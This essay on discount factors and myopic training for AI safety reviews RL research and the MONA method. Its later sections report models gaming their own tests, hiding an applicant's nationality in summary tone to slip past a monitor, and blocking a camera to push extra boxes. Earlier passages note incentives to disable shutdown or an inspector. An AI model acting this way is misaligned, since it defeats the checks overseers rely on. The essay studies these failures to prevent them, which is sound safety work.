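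The discount lowers the learned value of early steps toward reward, whether or not the designer wants the AGI to take them. An AGI that gets its reward from a supervisor's mark might start a careful piece of work or steal a password 100 steps before the mark. At γ = 0.9 the AGI gives almost no value to either, so the discount that keeps it from stealing the password also keeps it from starting the careful work.

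The loss can be large even in a small decision problem. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 per step at a routine job. It can instead spend ten steps learning a skill, earning nothing, and earn 2 per step after that. Working straight away is worth 1/(1−γ), and learning first is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

| γ | Value of working now | Value of learning first | Choice | Reward over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
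| 0.5 | 2 | 0.004 | Work | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 | Work | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23.9 | Learn | 1,980 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 180.9 | Learn | 1,980 |

The impatient program earns about half of what it could have. The choice changes at γ = 0.933, where the half-life is ten steps. Giving up all income to double it later is worthwhile only if the interruption is shorter than one half-life, so the program will spend at most 13 steps learning at γ = 0.95 and 68 at γ = 0.99.

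Learning a skill, buying more computers and disabling a shutdown mechanism all give up reward now for more reward later. A γ low enough to rule out the dangerous plans also rules out study, maintenance and preparation that sacrifice a similar amount of immediate reward and have similar delays.

### When a lower discount factor helps

The program in that example had exact information about what learning the skill would bring. An agent with little data or a poor model of the world can sometimes get more reward in the long run by using a lower γ than the one that matches its designer's real goal.

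Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent planning with an inaccurate model can choose better plans with a lower γ. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so the model's mistakes about what happens afterward don't affect its plan. As γ rises, more plans could be the best one, so chance errors in the model are more likely to make a bad plan look good.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower γ does inside TD learning. A regularizer is anything that keeps a learner from fitting the accidents of its data too closely. They proved that TD learning with a reduced γ gives exactly the same estimates as TD learning with the intended discount factor, γₑ, plus a penalty of βV(s)² on each value, where:

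β = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

The match also requires multiplying the rewards by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. If the intended factor γₑ is 0.99 and the reduced factor γ is 0.9, β is 0.05 and the rewards are multiplied by 1.1. On the chain, learning at s₀ stops when 1.1R − V − 0.1V = 0, which gives V = R. One step earlier, it stops when 0.99R − V − 0.1V = 0, which gives V = 0.9R, the same value that γ = 0.9 gives.

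The equivalence also works in the other direction. If a programmer leaves γ at 0.99 but adds this penalty to make learning more stable, value shrinks by a tenth with each step along the chain, and the nominal horizon falls from 100 steps to 10. The common penalty on large weights has the same form if the learner keeps a table of values and visits every situation equally often.

Amit and colleagues tested the benefit of a lower γ in 1,000 randomly generated 16-cell grid worlds. The learner estimated values for γ = 0.99 from one to eight runs of 50 steps. When it had only a few runs, a lower γ brought its estimates closer to the true values, and it needed stronger discounting the less data it had. Another method, which solves for all the values together, benefited from regularization at every amount of data they tried.

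The benefit was smaller when the learner visited some situations much more often than others, because the penalty barely affects values that the learner rarely updates. It was larger when the learner moved around its world slowly, so that a short run covered only a small, unrepresentative part of it.

A low γ therefore helps most when an agent has little experience. An agent with plenty of varied experience benefits less, but still avoids all short-term sacrifices whose larger rewards come much later. An AGI that could plan well over months would presumably have a model accurate enough that it would lose most of the benefit of a low γ.

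Neural networks, however, can do better with some discounting even after a great deal of experience. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on six tasks such as running, hopping and standing up. Each learner had an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated value. They tested critics with γ at 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best critic always had γ below 1, even though the score was the undiscounted total reward over at most 1,000 steps, which corresponds to γ = 1.

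Noise explains part of this result, since a critic with γ = 1 has to learn from the sum of up to 1,000 uncertain rewards. Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise by having the critic learn from one step at a time, and a γ below 1 still did better. They then let the critic average over several possible next steps, which should reduce noise further, but at γ = 1 this made performance significantly worse in four of the six tasks. They suggest that a critic with a long horizon generalises poorly to situations it hasn't trained on. The long horizon in the rats' ventral striatum also came with slow learning.

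These experiments favour mild discounting. Even the steepest setting had a nominal horizon of 20 steps, and most had 100 or more.

Zhang and colleagues also describe how programmers usually leave out a factor that theory requires. If the goal is discounted reward, the actor's update at step t should be multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, this would give updates from step 500 less than 1 percent of their full weight. What the update optimises without this factor is still an open problem, so finding γ = 0.99 in such an agent's code doesn't show that the agent is maximising reward discounted at that rate.

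### How AI developers set the discount

Developers sometimes use a low γ temporarily to aid training. Romoff and colleagues give the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. In 2018, OpenAI gradually raised the program's γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Other researchers have built programs that adjust their own γ during training to improve performance, so a safety limit on γ would have to constrain that adjustment too.

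Developers of language models now often set γ to 1. They can do this because every response ends, and it helps because responses are long. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as one step, γ = 0.99 would shrink the final reward to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of its size by the start of a 10,000-token response. Some work on agents that act over many turns uses discounting again, for example in RELACE's extra credit term for household tasks.

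Even at γ = 1, the reward signal can fade because of the trace parameter λ. A common training method judges each action by its "advantage", an estimate of how much better things went than expected. Romoff and colleagues give the formula, in which δ is the TD error:

A(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When the value estimates are still poor, the only informative error may be the one at the end, when the reward arrives. A token k steps earlier then gets (γλ)ᵏ of that error. The table gives this weight for γ = 1.

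| λ | 100 tokens earlier | 1,000 tokens earlier | 10,000 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2025 paper that introduced VC-PPO, a training method for long reasoning, identified this fading as one reason a standard method failed. VC-PPO and its successor VAPO use λ = 1 to train the value estimates. Both use a λ below 1 to judge actions, which reduces noise, but VAPO raises it toward 1 as responses get longer.

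A λ below 1 cannot replace a low γ as a safety limit. Accurate value estimates can carry the full reward back to the start however small λ is, as with eligibility traces on the simple chain. The fading caused by λ only makes those estimates harder to learn, and developers have a commercial reason to remove it.

### Different discounts for different estimates

A designer might hope to keep a short horizon for some purposes and a long one for others. Romoff and colleagues' method already divides value this way. If V₁ is the value for a discount factor γ₁, the difference W between it and the value for a larger factor γ₂ learns from this error:

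(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′) − W(s)

The short-horizon value V₁, scaled by γ₂ − γ₁, acts as the reward for learning W, the difference between the long-horizon and short-horizon values. With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.99, W one step before s₀ is 0.09 × 1, and adding V₁ = 0.9 gives the full long-horizon value of 0.99. V₁ can learn quickly and help train W. But an agent that acts on their sum is using the ordinary long-horizon value, which spreads just as far backward, and one that acts only on V₁ is short-sighted again.

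Gains and penalties could also have separate discount factors, say 0.9 for gains and 0.99 for penalties. This would make the agent less indifferent to late harm while leaving it with little interest in distant profits. But it would also give the agent a strong interest in preventing distant penalties, including by disabling the inspector who imposes them, since the value of doing so would be calculated with the higher discount factor.

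### Stopping value at a boundary

A learner can also cut off the backward spread of value at chosen points instead of shrinking it at every step. At each of these boundaries, the learner replaces γV(s′) with zero, as if the episode ended there. Between boundaries, it can use γ = 1. In a 40-step task with a boundary at the end, the first action gets full credit for a reward at step 40 and none for a reward at step 41.

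This lets the agent plan ahead within a task while keeping value from spreading between tasks, which is the idea behind BoMAI's episodes. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to prepare for later tasks. If it spends five steps writing notes that would save twenty steps tomorrow, it gets no reward for writing them.

Much of today's language-model training has boundaries of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer rewards each response according to a prediction of how people would rate it. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, thinks this limits long-term power-seeking but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Byrnes sees a similar limit in the newer practice of rewarding answers that a program can check, but expects that developers may give up that limit to get more capable models. When γ is 1, making the training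 task longer moves the boundary further out.

### Approval in place of learned foresight

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, puts a boundary after every step and supplies the missing foresight from outside. The agent chooses the action with the highest total of two rewards:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary TD learning would use γV(s′) instead of rᴬ, with the value learned from what actually happened later. *MONA* notes that leaving out γV(s′) is equivalent to setting γ = 0.

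At γ = 0, the monkey's switch gets no value from the juice that follows, but the monkey can still learn to press it if an overseer who knows about the juice approves. If a loose panel behind the switch leads to the whole supply of juice and the overseer doesn't know this, opening the panel earns no approval and gets no value from the juice either.

When the learner is a neural network, the researchers let the agent act through a whole task, then split the record into one-step episodes and add the approval to each step's reward. They train the network on these episodes with an otherwise ordinary algorithm. In the published code for one of their tests, γ is 1, so the agent is short-sighted only because the episodes are one step long.

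The paper proves that when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, but not by setting up ways to mislead the overseer later.

How well the agent performs depends on the forecast in the overseer's approval. If the approval equals an expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. If the approval equals the value function of the best possible strategy for the original reward, the agent learns to follow that strategy, even if it involves cheating. This is the same transfer of incentives as in Turner's thesis. MONA's safety comes from using a forecast that reflects what the overseer understands and wants.

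### Writing easy tests and hiding nationality

The researchers tested MONA on "multi-step reward hacking", meaning undesired strategies that need at least two steps working together to earn high reward. In every comparison, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A second model graded these tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The first model then wrote the solution and earned reward for passing its own tests.

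After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was cheating. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a "solution" that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests that neither model had written.

Mild discounting could not have prevented this. Easy tests earned the maximum reward in the first step and raised the reward in the second, so training with any γ above zero favored writing them.

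In the second test, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

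The ordinary model scored above 0.4, although a monitor checking the summaries found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to hide that information in its tone. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it listed the same facts but described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

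The monitor itself had little effect. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it.

### Blocking the camera

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a grid of 16 cells with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and each step subtracted 0.01. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the task as soon as it detected a box going in. An agent could get more reward by pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view, then pushing both into the hole.

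The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating at some horizons. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

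The safe range depended on how long the cheating took. When blocking the camera required more boxes, agents could look further ahead without learning to do it. A designer usually won't know the length of the shortest cheating strategy, so the paper advises estimating it conservatively.

MONA also corrected an agent that started with a strategy of always blocking the camera. Training replaced that strategy with the intended behaviour in about the time a new agent took to learn. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives, and doesn't work only by keeping it from discovering the strategy.

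### Approval that depends on results

Basing approval on an action's results can bring back unwanted behavior, even though seeing the results might seem to make an overseer better informed. In the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, and they gave the summary more approval when that decision earned more reward. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

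The approval had carried the value of the final decision back to the summary, even though the learner's own updates stopped after one step. At the extreme, an overseer could let the agent finish the task and then approve each action according to the total reward, which would recreate ordinary training.

Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve of the summary. The researchers expect it will often be best for the overseer to judge how useful an action looks without seeing what the agent does next.

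That rule restricts the agent to plans whose merits the overseer can recognise. The paper's example is move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake and later admired it. A MONA agent would have had difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for then-current systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

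### Why there is no guarantee

*MONA* explains in its "No Guarantees" appendix that looking further ahead usually earns an agent more reward and gives it more opportunities to cheat, but doesn't always do either. In a three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the most possible, and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent chooses the option with the better first step, which happens to be best overall. The second agent chooses the other option because the second step makes it look better than it is.

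A short-sighted agent may also start a long cheating strategy only because the first part happens to earn a high reward immediately. It then needs to look only a few steps ahead to finish. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for cheating strategies, but because they can happen, there is no simple proof that a short horizon rules out such strategies.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model could have written a solution that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small those steps must be for a very capable AI.

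Finally, a model may have picked up long-term aims from its pretraining text or from a "character" its developers gave it. MONA removes one incentive to cheat over many steps, but it can't ensure that the model has no others.

### A small replication

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the camera results and tried replacing the exact approval with approval learned from data. The first two columns below use data that the original researchers released rather than data from a full rerun.

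| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended strategy, and the other the probability that it belonged to the cheating one. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

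The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety. The agent failed at the task most of the time, and if it could barely push a box into a hole, it couldn't carry out a plan involving two boxes and a camera. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the cheating back.

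Exact approval in this test came from solving the whole grid. No one has a full solution for running a company or doing research, so the quality of learned approval will matter much more in those tasks.

### Objections from brain-like AGI

Byrnes rejects MONA for brain-like AGI mainly because it would make the AGI much less capable. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes expects "a very big alignment tax", meaning a large loss of usefulness in exchange for safety, once AI is powerful enough for alignment to matter. If so, an AI with a short horizon would still be less capable under MONA, because it would depend on its overseer's foresight. The program from the first example could learn its new skill only if an overseer saw in advance that the skill was worth ten steps without reward.

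Byrnes's second worry is that an AGI trained this way might develop long-term desires anyway. In a reply to *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Rohin Shah, one of MONA's inventors, argued that any reward depends on actions over some limited period. Training should therefore favour secret power-seeking only if it increases reward within that period, which Shah considers still quite short. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten, because many of the most valuable tasks depend on long memory and are hard to divide into small pieces.

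Byrnes accepts that long-term desires are possible but not certain, but doubts that the training period limits how far ahead a brain-like AGI would plan. People can imagine results decades away and find them attractive now. Byrnes's ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan, three times the longest period over which the child could have received rewards.
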